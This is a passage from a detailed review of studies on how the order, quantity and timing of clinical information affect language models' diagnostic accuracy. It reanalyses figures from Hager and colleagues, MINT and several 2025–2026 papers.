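| Pancreatitis | 538 | 18.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Mean of the four ranges | | 8.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

The "5–18%" that later papers quote from this experiment covers only each model's largest range. Order made almost no difference for appendicitis, which all three models diagnosed correctly at least 94% of the time in every order. The evidence for appendicitis is unusually plain, since 83% of the radiology reports directly describe an appendix that is dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid.

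Hager and colleagues' supplement gives the accuracy under each order, but its column for the usual order conflicts with the main text. For Llama 2 Chat, the column averages 64.1% over the four diseases, while the main text gives 58.8%. Another table in the supplement lists usual-order accuracies that average 58.8%. Combined with the other five columns, these accuracies reproduce all twelve ranges in the main text, so they are almost certainly correct.

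Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed 355 of the 538 patients with pancreatitis (65.99%) when it received the imaging first, then the examination, then the laboratory results. When the imaging and laboratory results were swapped, it diagnosed 271 correctly (50.37%), 84 fewer. In the usual order it diagnosed 258 correctly, and the gap between this result and the first is the model's range of 18 points.

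Putting the laboratory results last instead of the imaging increased the number of correct diagnoses by 84 for pancreatitis, ten for diverticulitis and eight for appendicitis, but reduced it by 51 for cholecystitis. The net gain was only 51 out of 2,400 patients, or about 2%.

The best order differed between diseases. One of Hager and colleagues' main conclusions is that doctors would therefore have to guess the disease before choosing an order, which defeats the purpose of asking a model. The accuracies in the supplement suggest a milder problem. Llama 2 Chat averaged 58.8% over the four diseases in the usual order. Using the best order for each disease would have raised this to 64.3%, and using imaging, then examination, then laboratory results for every patient would have raised it to 62.1%. One fixed order would therefore have captured more than half of the possible gain for Llama 2 Chat,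 and about four-fifths of it for OASST. However, the best fixed order was different for each model, and picking it after seeing the results makes it look better than it would on new patients.

### Primacy or recency?

Accuracy can show whether early or late information had more influence only if we know which part of the case pointed to the right answer. In a separate test in which the models saw only one kind of result besides the history, imaging was the most useful kind for every disease except pancreatitis, where laboratory results were. This allows a rough test for recency. If the models showed it, accuracy should be higher for cholecystitis when imaging follows the laboratory results, and for pancreatitis when the laboratory results follow imaging.

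Imaging comes before the laboratory results in three of the six orders and after them in the other three. The next table shows the average accuracy (%) for each group, with the imaging-first group on the left of each pair.

| Disease | More useful part | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | Imaging | 95.6 / 95.2 | 97.5 / 96.9 | 97.0 / 96.5 |
| Cholecystitis | Imaging | 40.2 / 47.7 | 67.4 / 62.5 | 38.1 / 39.1 |
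| Diverticulitis | Imaging | 46.4 / 42.7 | 48.0 / 45.6 | 52.5 / 53.6 |
| Pancreatitis | Laboratory results | 63.1 / 50.5 | 64.6 / 65.1 | 78.3 / 75.0 |

Llama 2 Chat's results fit recency for cholecystitis and, very clearly, for pancreatitis. Its accuracy on pancreatitis was at least 60% in all three orders that put the laboratory results after the imaging, and at most 53% in the three that put them before it. But on diverticulitis it did better when the imaging came earlier, which looks like primacy. OASST shows what looks like primacy for cholecystitis, the opposite of Llama 2 Chat, and almost no difference for pancreatitis. WizardLM's results slightly favor recency in three diseases, by one to three points. Its accuracy varied most on cholecystitis, mostly with the position of the examination. It was about 41% when the examination came last and 37% otherwise.

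The effect of order therefore has no general direction, even among three models built on the same base. In contrast, the family physicians in Bergus and Chapman's experiments showed recency each time, although those experiments measured probabilities and tested far fewer orders.

It is also unclear whether Llama 2 Chat diagnosed pancreatitis better when the laboratory results came last or only diagnosed it more often. Hager and colleagues scored each disease by the share of its patients whom the model diagnosed correctly, so a model that answered "pancreatitis" for everyone would score 100% on pancreatitis. The loss on cholecystitis suggests that at least some of the gain came from the model switching its answer from cholecystitis to pancreatitis. That would make sense medically, since gallstones often cause pancreatitis, and these patients' scans can draw attention to the gallbladder while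 their blood tests point to the pancreas. The supplement reports false positives only for the usual order, so we can't tell whether false diagnoses of pancreatitis increased when the laboratory results came last.

### Chance, wording and text limits

Hager and colleagues ran each order only once, but they used greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, and describe the results as fully reproducible. Random sampling therefore can't explain the ranges.

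A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still change its answer for trivial reasons. When two diagnoses are nearly tied, almost any edit can change which one the model gives, and moving a whole block of text is a big edit. If order mattered only in this way, borderline patients would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Even if all 538 pancreatitis patients had been borderline, the net change between two orders would then have a standard deviation of only about 23 patients (the square root of 538). Llama 2 Chat's net change of 84 is more than three and a half times that, which is very unlikely to be chance, even though the pair of orders was picked from 15 possible pairs for its striking difference.

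The small ranges, however, could be due to chance. WizardLM's 2.7-point range on diverticulitis amounts to seven patients, and each of the appendicitis ranges amounts to seven or eight. Random changes in the diagnoses of a few dozen borderline cases could produce differences of that size.

Hager and colleagues also changed the wording of the question, which allows a comparison with the effect of order. When they asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis fell by 10.6 points, about twice its range across all six orders. For WizardLM, the order of the evidence mattered no more than the choice of one word in the question. Order mattered more for Llama 2 Chat on pancreatitis, where asking for the "primary diagnosis" raised accuracy by 8.7 points, about half the range across orders. The comparison tends to favor order, because the gap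 between the highest and lowest of six results is usually larger than the difference between two.

Text limits could also explain the order effect. The models could handle only 4,096 tokens (typically words or parts of words), or roughly 2,400 words. The average case had 2,080 tokens, but the longest had 15,023. If the software had cut off whatever didn't fit, the part placed last would have lost the most text, and the apparent order effect would have been due to missing information.

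The method avoided this by shortening the imaging text. When a case was too long, the model first summarised each radiology report separately and then, if necessary, all the imaging together. In rare cases, the software then removed words from the imaging summary. Imaging therefore lost detail wherever it appeared in the prompt, and the part at the end had no special disadvantage. The summaries may have made imaging less useful, but that would affect all six orders.

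Two other settings limit how far the results apply to current systems. The researchers used versions of the models compressed to 4 bits per parameter so that each would fit on a single graphics processor. The prompt also told the models to write only a diagnosis, so they had to answer immediately after the last piece of evidence. Many newer models write out some reasoning first, in which they can go back to earlier findings. The experiment didn't test written reasoning, so it is unknown whether it would have reduced these order effects.

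### What newer models do with the same cases

A group that includes Hager tested newer models on the full-information cases in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) to check a new way of extracting information from discharge summaries. They report no test of order. Accuracy ranged from 82.0% for Qwen 3.5 2B, which has only two billion parameters, to 90.4% for Qwen 3.6 35B. With the information in the usual order, the older models Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM had correctly diagnosed about 66%, 75% and 71% of the 2,400 patients. (These figures are higher than the models' averages over the four diseases because the easiest disease, appendicitis, has the most patients.) The comparison isn't exact because Schwethelm and colleagues rebuilt the case texts and could leave out examination findings that doctors recorded only at discharge, after the diagnosis.

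Such high accuracy makes a large order effect less likely. The older models' near-perfect results on appendicitis hardly changed with order, perhaps because the evidence was so clear. But a model that gets 90% right in one order could still get far fewer right in another, and only testing the other orders would show whether it does.

Newer models tend to follow something close to the usual order when they can choose what to look at. Schwethelm and colleagues also built a set of 10,000 cases with 19 diseases, in which the model has to request each item. Every model they tested almost always began with the patient's record and the physical examination, and requested imaging more selectively. For Llama 2 Chat and WizardLM, the usual order had been the worst of the six orders on average, by a small margin.

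*From Hindsight to Foresight* reports the closest recent experiment on general cases, which reordered fixed sets of facts. One test reversed a favourable sequence. Another took the facts a model had gathered for itself and re-ranked them without knowledge of the diagnosis. The running score rose from 34.3 to 43.7 after this re-ranking, but again, that score does not measure the accuracy of a final answer based on the whole case.

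### Swapping the halves of a note

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) did measure final answers, and it included models released as recently as April 2026. The patients were children with suspected appendicitis at two German hospitals, 202 in Regensburg and 301 in Düsseldorf. The task was to decide whether each child had appendicitis.

The hospital data came as tables, so the researchers had to turn it into notes. They inserted each child's values into a fixed template and had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite the result as a natural first-person account. For the reordered version, they swapped the first and second halves of the template before having the model rewrite it.

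The researchers compared six language models with their own hybrid system, ClaMPAPP. The hybrid uses Llama 3.1 8B only to extract findings from the note, such as temperature, white cell count and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound. Fixed rules then delete impossible values, and XGBoost, a conventional classifier that combines many small decision trees, makes the prediction. XGBoost was trained on data from 580 other children in Regensburg.

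The table shows accuracy (%) on the original and swapped notes.

| System | Regensburg, original | Regensburg, swapped | Düsseldorf, original | Düsseldorf, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (ClaMPAPP) | 85.1 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 76.4 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 75.2 | 51.5 | 72.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | 62.4 | 70.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 58.4 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.8 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
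| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| OASST-Pythia 12B | 43.6 | 44.6 | 73.1 | 74.1 |

Bateni and Abdolali conclude that reordering markedly degrades language models. This was true of five of the six models in Regensburg, where GPT-5.5 lost 12 points and o3-pro lost 24. In Düsseldorf, reordering made all six more accurate and the hybrid less accurate.

Part of the explanation is probably that appendicitis affected 43% of the Regensburg children and 76% of the Düsseldorf children. After the swap, GPT-5.5, o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all diagnosed appendicitis more often in both places. GPT-5.5's appendicitis diagnoses rose from 103 to 124 in Regensburg and from 162 to 209 in Düsseldorf. Diagnosing a disease more often improves accuracy where most patients have it and reduces accuracy where most don't.

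That explains the Düsseldorf results fairly well. GPT-5.5 found 37 more of the 230 children with appendicitis there, but gave ten more false alarms among the other 71. It doesn't fully explain the Regensburg results, where GPT-5.5 gave 23 more false alarms and also missed two more children with the disease. On the swapped notes, o3-pro did worse than always answering "no appendicitis", which would have been right 57% of the time.

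The order of the halves may not be the only cause, because the language model rewrote each version separately. In a check of 31 rewritten Regensburg notes, 17 contained at least one error, such as an omitted or contradicted finding. There were only 21 errors in about 620 checked items, but if the swapped notes have the same error rate and the errors are independent, only about one pair in five would be free of errors in both versions. The wording also changed, and Yang and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment suggests that this alone can alter answers. A good control would have been to rewrite the unswapped template a second time and measure the change in accuracy. Without that control, the experiment measures the effect of giving the models a new version of the note, and only part of that effect may be due to order.

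There is still good reason to expect the hybrid to be less sensitive to order. A language model that diagnoses directly has to weigh the whole note, and the position of each finding can affect its weight. Extraction breaks the task into small questions, such as what the child's temperature was, and a single sentence usually answers each one. The answers go into fixed places in a table, so the classifier receives the same input and gives the same prediction for both versions of a note unless the change in order causes an extraction error.

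Llama 3.1 8B provides the most direct test of this idea because it worked both alone and as the extractor in the hybrid. After the swap, it got 38 fewer Regensburg children right alone, while the hybrid using it got nine fewer right. The hybrid missed no child with appendicitis in the swapped notes but gave 11 more false alarms, so some extraction errors evidently got through. The rules that check the values can catch a temperature of 50 °C but not a wrong value that is plausible.

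The Düsseldorf figures are a weaker test of the hybrid. For the original notes there, the paper reports exactly the same counts of right and wrong answers for the hybrid as for a different classifier, LightGBM, which used the hospital's tables directly. One of the two rows may be a copying error, so the apparent drop from 80.7% to 76.4% may not measure the effect of the swap.

The hybrid was more accurate in Regensburg, but its classifier had learned from children at the same hospital, while the language models had no such training. The classifier also uses the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child first arrives and which probably depends on whether the child had surgery for appendicitis. Including it could make the hybrid look more accurate than it would be in an emergency department. It could also make the hybrid look less sensitive to order, if the prediction depends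 heavily on this one easily extracted number.

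## What happens when findings are added

Unlike reordering the same findings, adding a new one often should change the diagnosis, so a change alone is not a sign of faulty reasoning. Even a change from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one can be reasonable. For example, if a scan of a patient with pancreatitis shows gallstones and a swollen gallbladder, there is good reason to suspect cholecystitis, even though that diagnosis is wrong in this case.

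Over many patients, however, relevant information should not make diagnoses less accurate. Call the findings so far x, the possible results of a new test y, and the candidate diagnoses d. For a reasoner with correct probabilities,

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\max_d P(d\mid x,y)\;\ge\;\max_d P(d\mid x)$$

The left side is the average chance of being correct with the test, and the right side is the chance without it. The reasoner could always ignore the test and keep the old answer, so choosing the best answer for each result can't lower the average chance of being correct. A fall in overall accuracy therefore suggests a fault in how the reasoner uses the information.

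This guarantee does not hold for each disease separately. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have disease A, 40 have disease B, and nothing yet distinguishes them. The best policy is to answer "A" every time, which is right for 60 patients. A test that identifies each disease correctly 80% of the time raises the number of correct diagnoses to 80, but accuracy on disease A falls from 100% to 80% even though the reasoning is perfect.

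### History plus one kind of test

Besides reordering their abdominal pain cases, Hager and colleagues tested the three Llama 2 models on partial cases, which contained the history and only one of the examination, the laboratory results or the imaging. For almost every disease, the models did better with one of these partial cases than with the complete case in the usual order.

Some models were more accurate with the history and one type of test than with all the findings. When only imaging was added to the history, accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 percentage points higher for Llama 2 Chat and 16.5 points higher for WizardLM. When only laboratory results were added, accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher for Llama 2 Chat, 9.5 for OASST and 8.6 for WizardLM. Choosing the best test for each disease would have raised average accuracy over the four diseases by 13.4 points for Llama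 2 Chat, 6.7 for WizardLM and 3.1 for OASST. For Llama 2 Chat, that gain is more than twice the gain from choosing the best order for each disease.

Hager and colleagues conclude that the models could not pick out the key facts from a full record, and that relevant information interfered with their diagnoses. The complete cases contained enough evidence, since four hospital doctors who read 80 of them diagnosed about 89% correctly on average.

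As with choosing the best order, the objection is that nobody can choose the best test for a disease without already suspecting the disease. Hager and colleagues add that the model's answer would then no longer be an independent second opinion.

The objection also applies to the experiment's evidence on distraction. The 13.4-point gain comes from giving laboratory results to the patients with pancreatitis and scans to the patients with cholecystitis. As with reordering, the model may have answered "pancreatitis" more often, which the score doesn't penalise. It would be fairer to give every patient the same single test and look at all four diseases together.

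When the models had to request each test themselves, and so worked with less information, their average accuracy was 11 to 13 points lower than with the complete case. Part of that loss may come from the more complicated format, since the models often made errors in their requests.

Removing normal laboratory results avoids the objection, because it requires only the reference range for each test, not a suspected diagnosis. Hager and colleagues report that this filter generally improved accuracy on the complete cases. Normal results are still evidence (a normal level of pancreatic enzymes argues against pancreatitis), so a good reasoner should not benefit from losing them. But these models were poor at telling normal from abnormal. Given a result and its reference range, Llama 2 Chat correctly classified only 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones, while OASST correctly classified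 70.2% and 77.2%. When every result listed is abnormal, the model no longer has to make that distinction. The list is also shorter, which may also have helped.

The models' text limit is another possible cause. Imaging reports in long cases were shortened to fit it, which affected all six orders equally but would have affected the complete cases here more than the shorter ones. Some of the gain on cholecystitis could therefore come from fuller imaging reports in the shorter cases. This can't explain the gain on pancreatitis, because the laboratory results were intact in both versions.

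### Results with newer models

When Schwethelm and colleagues reran the complete cases, the newer models they tested diagnosed 82–90% of the patients correctly. Two Qwen models had the lowest and highest scores, and those in between included Gemini 3.5 Flash (88.7%), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (87.4%) and Gemma 4 31B (86.7%). Turning on longer reasoning made little difference, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 88.6% and lowering Qwen 3.6 35B from 90.4% to 89.3%.

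The rerun had no version with the history and a single test, so it can't show directly whether the extra information still does harm. Qwen 3.6's overall accuracy was 90.4%, so showing it less information could raise that by at most 9.6 points. The extra information could still lower accuracy by more than that on one of the less common diseases.

Several experiments have withheld information from newer models, which usually lowered their accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B, a later Meta model with as many parameters as Llama 2 Chat, became less accurate when *MedClarify* (2026) hid one of six categories of information at a time, such as symptoms or imaging. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), leaving out examination or laboratory findings also lowered accuracy, more so for commercial models than for open ones. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026)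 instead added relevant information step by step, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 rose roughly linearly.

Many of these cases come from exams or published case collections, where details are usually included for a reason, while hospital records contain far more irrelevant information. *EarlyDx* (2026) is closer to practice because it uses emergency department encounters. It measures F1, which penalizes false alarms as well as missed diagnoses, so a model can't raise its score just by naming a disease more often. For a four-billion-parameter model, removing radiology lowered overall F1 by 0.09, removing laboratory results lowered it by 0.05, and removing the earlier history lowered it by 0.03. The losses were much larger when the missing test was central to the diagnosis. For example, removing radiology lowered F1 for fractures by 0.37.

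*Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a less consistent benefit. It used the radiology reports of 301 patients whose liver, lung or breast disease had been confirmed by tissue examination. Three models received three versions of each case, each in a new chat. The first version contained basic patient details and the imaging findings, the second added the chief complaint or clinical history, and the third added the key laboratory results. The table shows the percentage of patients whose disease the models identified correctly.

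| Patients | Model | Imaging | Plus complaint or history | Plus laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver (101) | DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.3 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 64.4 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Lung (92) | DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5 | 76.1 | 69.6 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 73.9 | 69.6 | 71.7 |
| Breast (108) | DeepSeek-R1 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 65.7 |
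| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 66.7 | 64.8 | 63.9 |

No difference between these versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with about 100 patients in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gain. In the liver group, all three models correctly diagnosed seven or eight more patients with all the information than with imaging alone. Across all patients and models, accuracy was 68.4% with imaging alone, 70.1% with the complaint or history added, and 69.9% with the laboratory results added as well.

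The lung results look most like those of 2024, since DeepSeek-R1 made six fewer correct diagnoses and Gemini 2.5 Pro seven fewer when laboratory results were added. But accuracy is a poor measure of diagnostic ability in this group. From imaging alone, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed all 68 patients with cancer and none of the 24 with benign disease, so its accuracy of 73.9% was just the share of patients who had cancer. Its apparent decline when it was given more information started from a score that required no ability to tell benign disease from cancer.

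Added findings also made little difference in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026), which used emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. Four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. Their accuracy averaged 25.2% when they had only the patient's sex and chief complaint, and 25.4% when they also had vital signs and past medical history. In a separate test, real laboratory results raised the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by only one to two percentage points. The larger model gained four points on 175 cases in which laboratory tests usually settle the diagnosis, so it did make some use of the results.

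Histories from discharge summaries had a much larger effect, raising the four models' average to 45.3%. Doctors write these summaries after the diagnosis is known and may select the facts that fit it. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not shrink the advantage. Some of the advantage is legitimate, because a doctor at the bedside would also have heard part of the history, and Zhu and colleagues treat the whole advantage as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The histories in the 2024 experiment also came from discharge summaries. If they already suggested the diagnosis, the test results would have added less, and any harm from extra text would have been easier to see.

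Studies that reveal a case in stages seem to show much larger benefits, but they change the question along with the information. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases. At best, the models identified 62–72% of the conditions that the history and examination could not rule out. With the test results added, they chose the right final diagnosis 97–98% of the time. When they had to choose suitable tests between these two steps, their best scores were only 39–51% despite having more information than at the start, so the type of question evidently matters a great deal. The researchers also gave the models the correct answers to all the earlier steps.

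*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses, which gave credit only for a complete list with no wrong entries. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. This suggests that the added findings did not severely distract the models, at least in short teaching cases.

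None of these experiments found a loss in a newer model as large as those reported in 2024, and most found that relevant information helped or had no effect. The large losses probably reflect the weakness of the Llama 2 models more than a general property of language models. However, nobody appears to have repeated the original comparison on the same patients with a newer model, and the lung results do not rule out smaller losses.

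### Length and position

Adding a finding also lengthens the prompt and may push the earlier findings further from the point where the model answers. A loss of accuracy could come from the content of the new finding, the extra length, or the changed position of the earlier findings.

In the usual order of the pancreatitis cases, the imaging reports came after the laboratory results. Removing the examination and imaging put the laboratory results last, but so did moving them to the end of the complete case. The next table compares the gain from showing only the history and laboratory results with the range across the six orders of the complete case, which is the largest gain reordering could have produced.

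| Model | Gain from laboratory results alone (points) | Range across orders (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 21.6 | 18.0 |
| OASST | 9.5 | 1.7 |
| WizardLM | 8.6 | 5.0 |

Llama 2 Chat did best with the laboratory results last and worst in the usual order, so reordering gained the full 18 points without removing any information. Position could therefore explain most of what looks like a problem of too much information. It doesn't explain the results for OASST, which order hardly affected, or for Llama 2 Chat on cholecystitis, where the imaging already came last in the usual order and showing it alone still gained 18.5 points.

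Longer inputs can make a model less accurate even when the relevant evidence stays close to the question. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant text to maths, coding and general knowledge problems. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when they put all the relevant evidence immediately before the question, so that only the length had changed. In another version, they stopped the model from attending to the filler, so that only the greater distance between evidence and question remained, and accuracy still fell.

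These models were older, and most of their inputs were much longer than the abdominal cases, which averaged about 2,000 tokens, so the effect may differ in size for those cases. Du and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4o to repeat the relevant evidence before solving the problem improved its accuracy on a long-text test by up to four percent.

A clinical experiment could separate the three causes by replacing the new finding with neutral text of the same length in the same place. The difference between the two versions would measure the effect of the finding's content. Neither Hager and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included this control. Without it, a small gain from extra findings may understate how much their content helped, because the longer prompt may have cancelled part of the benefit.

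## When early findings trigger an early diagnosis

In the experiments on complete records, the models could not answer until they had received everything. When evidence arrives over several turns, they can answer early. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* introduced the MINT benchmark in April 2026 to study this. Its data show that many models answer too soon. The paper also claims that early laboratory results make the problem worse, but its evidence for this is much weaker.

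### Asking the question first or last

MINT consists of 1,035 multiple-choice cases, 600 of them from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The rest come from another exam collection, a question bank and two sets of dermatology cases. A language model split each case into parts, such as the chief complaint, vital signs or laboratory results, and reworded each part as a message. Cases have about nine turns on average.

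Splitting and rewording the text can lose information, so the researchers checked for this by joining the messages back together and giving them to the models in one prompt. Accuracy was on average only 0.76 percentage points lower than with the original text, so lost information can explain little of any larger drop.

The researchers then ran two versions of each conversation with 11 models. In the question-first version, the model gets the question and answer options before any clinical information. After each message, it can wait, answer or change an earlier answer, and it is instructed to wait if it has too little information. In the question-last version, the model gets the same messages in the same order, but the question and options appear only at the end.

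The table shows accuracy (%) on the MedQA cases for six of the models.

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 0.8 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 21.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 0.2 | 86.0 |
| Med42 70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
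| MedGemma 27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 75.6 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 67.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 57.0 |

First answers were much less accurate than answers based on the whole case, but they rested on less evidence, so the gap doesn't by itself show poor reasoning. Comparing the final answers in the two versions is a better test of lasting harm, because by then the model has received all the information in both. GPT-5 mini's final accuracy was nearly the same in both versions (94.8% and 95.0%), and GPT-OSS 20B's was slightly higher with the question first. But putting the question first lowered final accuracy by 11 points for Med42 70B and 25 points for MedGemma 1.5 4B.

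The difference comes from how often the models corrected themselves. GPT-5 mini went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20.0% of cases, and from right to wrong in 1.7%. Since 23.5% of its first answers were wrong, it corrected about 85% of them. MedGemma 1.5 4B corrected only about 3% of its wrong first answers. For the three commercial models, the ratio of corrections to changes from right to wrong averaged 10.6. The paper's abstract presents this average as a maximum ("up to"), but some individual ratios were much higher. Some of the small models lost more right answers than they gained.

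The paper also reports that over 55% of answers came within the first two turns. This figure appears alongside a chart of GPT-5 mini alone, so it may not describe the other models, which varied widely in when they first answered. In cases with nine turns, Med42 70B gave its first answer at turn 1 on average, GPT-5 mini at turn 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5 and MedGemma 27B at turn 7.2. Med42 70B answered 99.9% of cases from the question and options alone, before receiving any information about the patient.

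That model also accounts for the largest reported benefit of delaying the question, a gain of 62.6 points. On one set of 99 dermatology cases, Med42 70B's first answers were guesses made before it had read the case, and 29.3% of them were right. Its accuracy was 91.9% when the question came last.

Some models instead waited too long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never answered 21.7% of the MedQA cases in the question-first version, even after receiving all the evidence. The accuracy figures in the table evidently leave these cases out. If they count as wrong, Claude diagnosed 73% of the cases correctly, compared with about 89% when the question came last. By the same count, MedGemma 27B falls to 38%, compared with 75%. The published instructions do not identify the last message, so these models may have been waiting for more information. Putting the question last prevents early guesses, but it also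 makes clear when to answer.

Answering early does more damage when the first answer is final. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested this in conversations that ended at the first answer. When a model had answered too early and wrongly, the researchers showed it the remaining evidence up to the point where the findings were sufficient. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis then became the most probable one in 49.2–78.4% of these cases, so the models could have recognised many of the diagnoses they missed if they had waited.

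Instructions to be careful seem to help only partly. MINT's instructions already told the models to wait. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, and five leading models still picked a wrong option 55–81% of the time. Prompts that emphasised safety reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. This tests whether models decline to answer, which is not quite the same as waiting for the next finding, but both require a model to withhold an answer when it does not yet have a good one.

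MINT describes delaying the question as mainly an experimental control, not a realistic way to use a model. Patients and doctors often want an opinion before all the results are in, and they rarely supply a list of options. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same cases, asked models for the diagnosis after all the evidence, with and without options. Average accuracy over seven models was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. So the high question-last scores in MINT depend partly on the options, not only on when the question is asked.

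### Moving only the laboratory results

MINT also tested whether laboratory results trigger early answers. In the 249 MedQA cases that include laboratory results, the researchers put the question first and moved only those results, placing them at turn 2, 5 or 10 of ten.

When laboratory results came at turn 2, GPT-5 mini gave its first answer immediately after them in 75.0% of cases. That share fell to 13.9% when the results came at turn 5 and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. The researchers conclude that laboratory results are a "strong lure" that leads models to answer prematurely.

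These percentages correspond to exactly 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36. The paper's separate figures fit 25 cases for diseases where laboratory tests are central to the diagnosis and 11 for other diseases, which also adds up to 36. The comparison therefore seems to cover only 36 of the 249 cases, though a fall from 27 to 3 is still far too large to be chance.

The bigger problem is that a model can give a first answer only once. GPT-5 mini had probably answered most cases before turn 10, so the laboratory results could trigger a first answer in only a few. If it had answered 31 of the 36 cases by then, three first answers among the remaining five would be a rate of 60%, not 8.3%. A fairer comparison would count only the cases the model had not yet answered. It would also include how often the model answers at turn 2 when it receives something other than laboratory results.

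Even if laboratory results do make a model answer earlier, its answers may not be premature, because a blood test can be enough to make the diagnosis. If early results make a model answer too soon, its first answers should be less accurate than when the results come later. The next table shows accuracy (%) with the laboratory results at turns 2, 5 and 10, in that order.

| Model | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
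|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.8 / 77.6 / 77.1 | 95.1 / 94.3 / 96.8 | 96.3 / 95.9 / 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 / 75.6 / 69.1 | 80.9 / 78.5 / 71.1 | 93.5 / 90.2 / 92.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2 / 49.8 / 50.2 | 58.2 / 56.2 / 53.4 | 59.0 / 59.4 / 58.6 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.2 / 61.8 / 59.0 | 64.7 / 66.7 / 64.7 | 77.1 / 77.5 / 79.9 |

GPT-5 mini's first answers were equally accurate wherever the laboratory results appeared, though it may have answered sooner when they came early. When the question came last, its accuracy was about 96% in every arrangement. Individual diagnoses may still have changed with the position of the results.

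The researchers argue that early laboratory results cause more errors when diagnosing diseases for which such tests matter less. The breakdown by disease partly supports this. In dermatology, neurology and paediatrics, the researchers' examples, GPT-5 mini's first answer was right in 20 of 31 cases with early results and 26 of 31 with late ones. But in obstetrics and gynaecology, it was right in 15 of 23 cases with early results and only 11 of 23 with late ones. With groups this small, it's hard to tell a real pattern from chance.

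The clearest effect in the table contradicts the advice to hold back laboratory results until late. With the question first, Claude Sonnet 4.6's final diagnosis was right in 80.9% of cases when the results came early and 71.1% when they came late, a difference of 22 cases. These figures appear to count unanswered cases as wrong, and Claude left 14 more cases unanswered when the results came late, which could explain at most 14 of the 22. Qwen3 4B's final accuracy also fell by about five points with late results.

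The abstract nevertheless says that saving important evidence for later turns prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points. When laboratory results came late, Claude's accuracy was 92.37% if the question came last, while its first answers were 69.08% accurate if the question came first. This gap of 23.29 points matches the abstract's figure, but the laboratory results came late in both conditions, so their position can't have caused it. When the question came last, moving the results from early to late lowered Claude's accuracy by about one point.

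In this experiment, the timing of the question had a large effect, but the timing of the laboratory results had little effect on first-answer accuracy and no consistent effect on final accuracy.

### How an earlier answer affects later ones

In MINT's question-first conversations, a wrong first answer remains visible to the model. If the model repeats it at the end, it may be relying on that earlier answer, or the case may still be hard for it. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) separated these explanations by changing the earlier judgment while keeping the patient's data fixed.

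The study used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At up to four points during the first 24 hours, a model estimated the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within the next 24 hours. One version of the prompt contained only the patient's current data, and another also included the model's previous assessment.

Including the previous assessment made new estimates from Qwen3 8B, the main model, less accurate in 46.2% of 4,580 comparisons and more accurate in 30.3%. The average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Average error also rose for seven other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, though only slightly for some.

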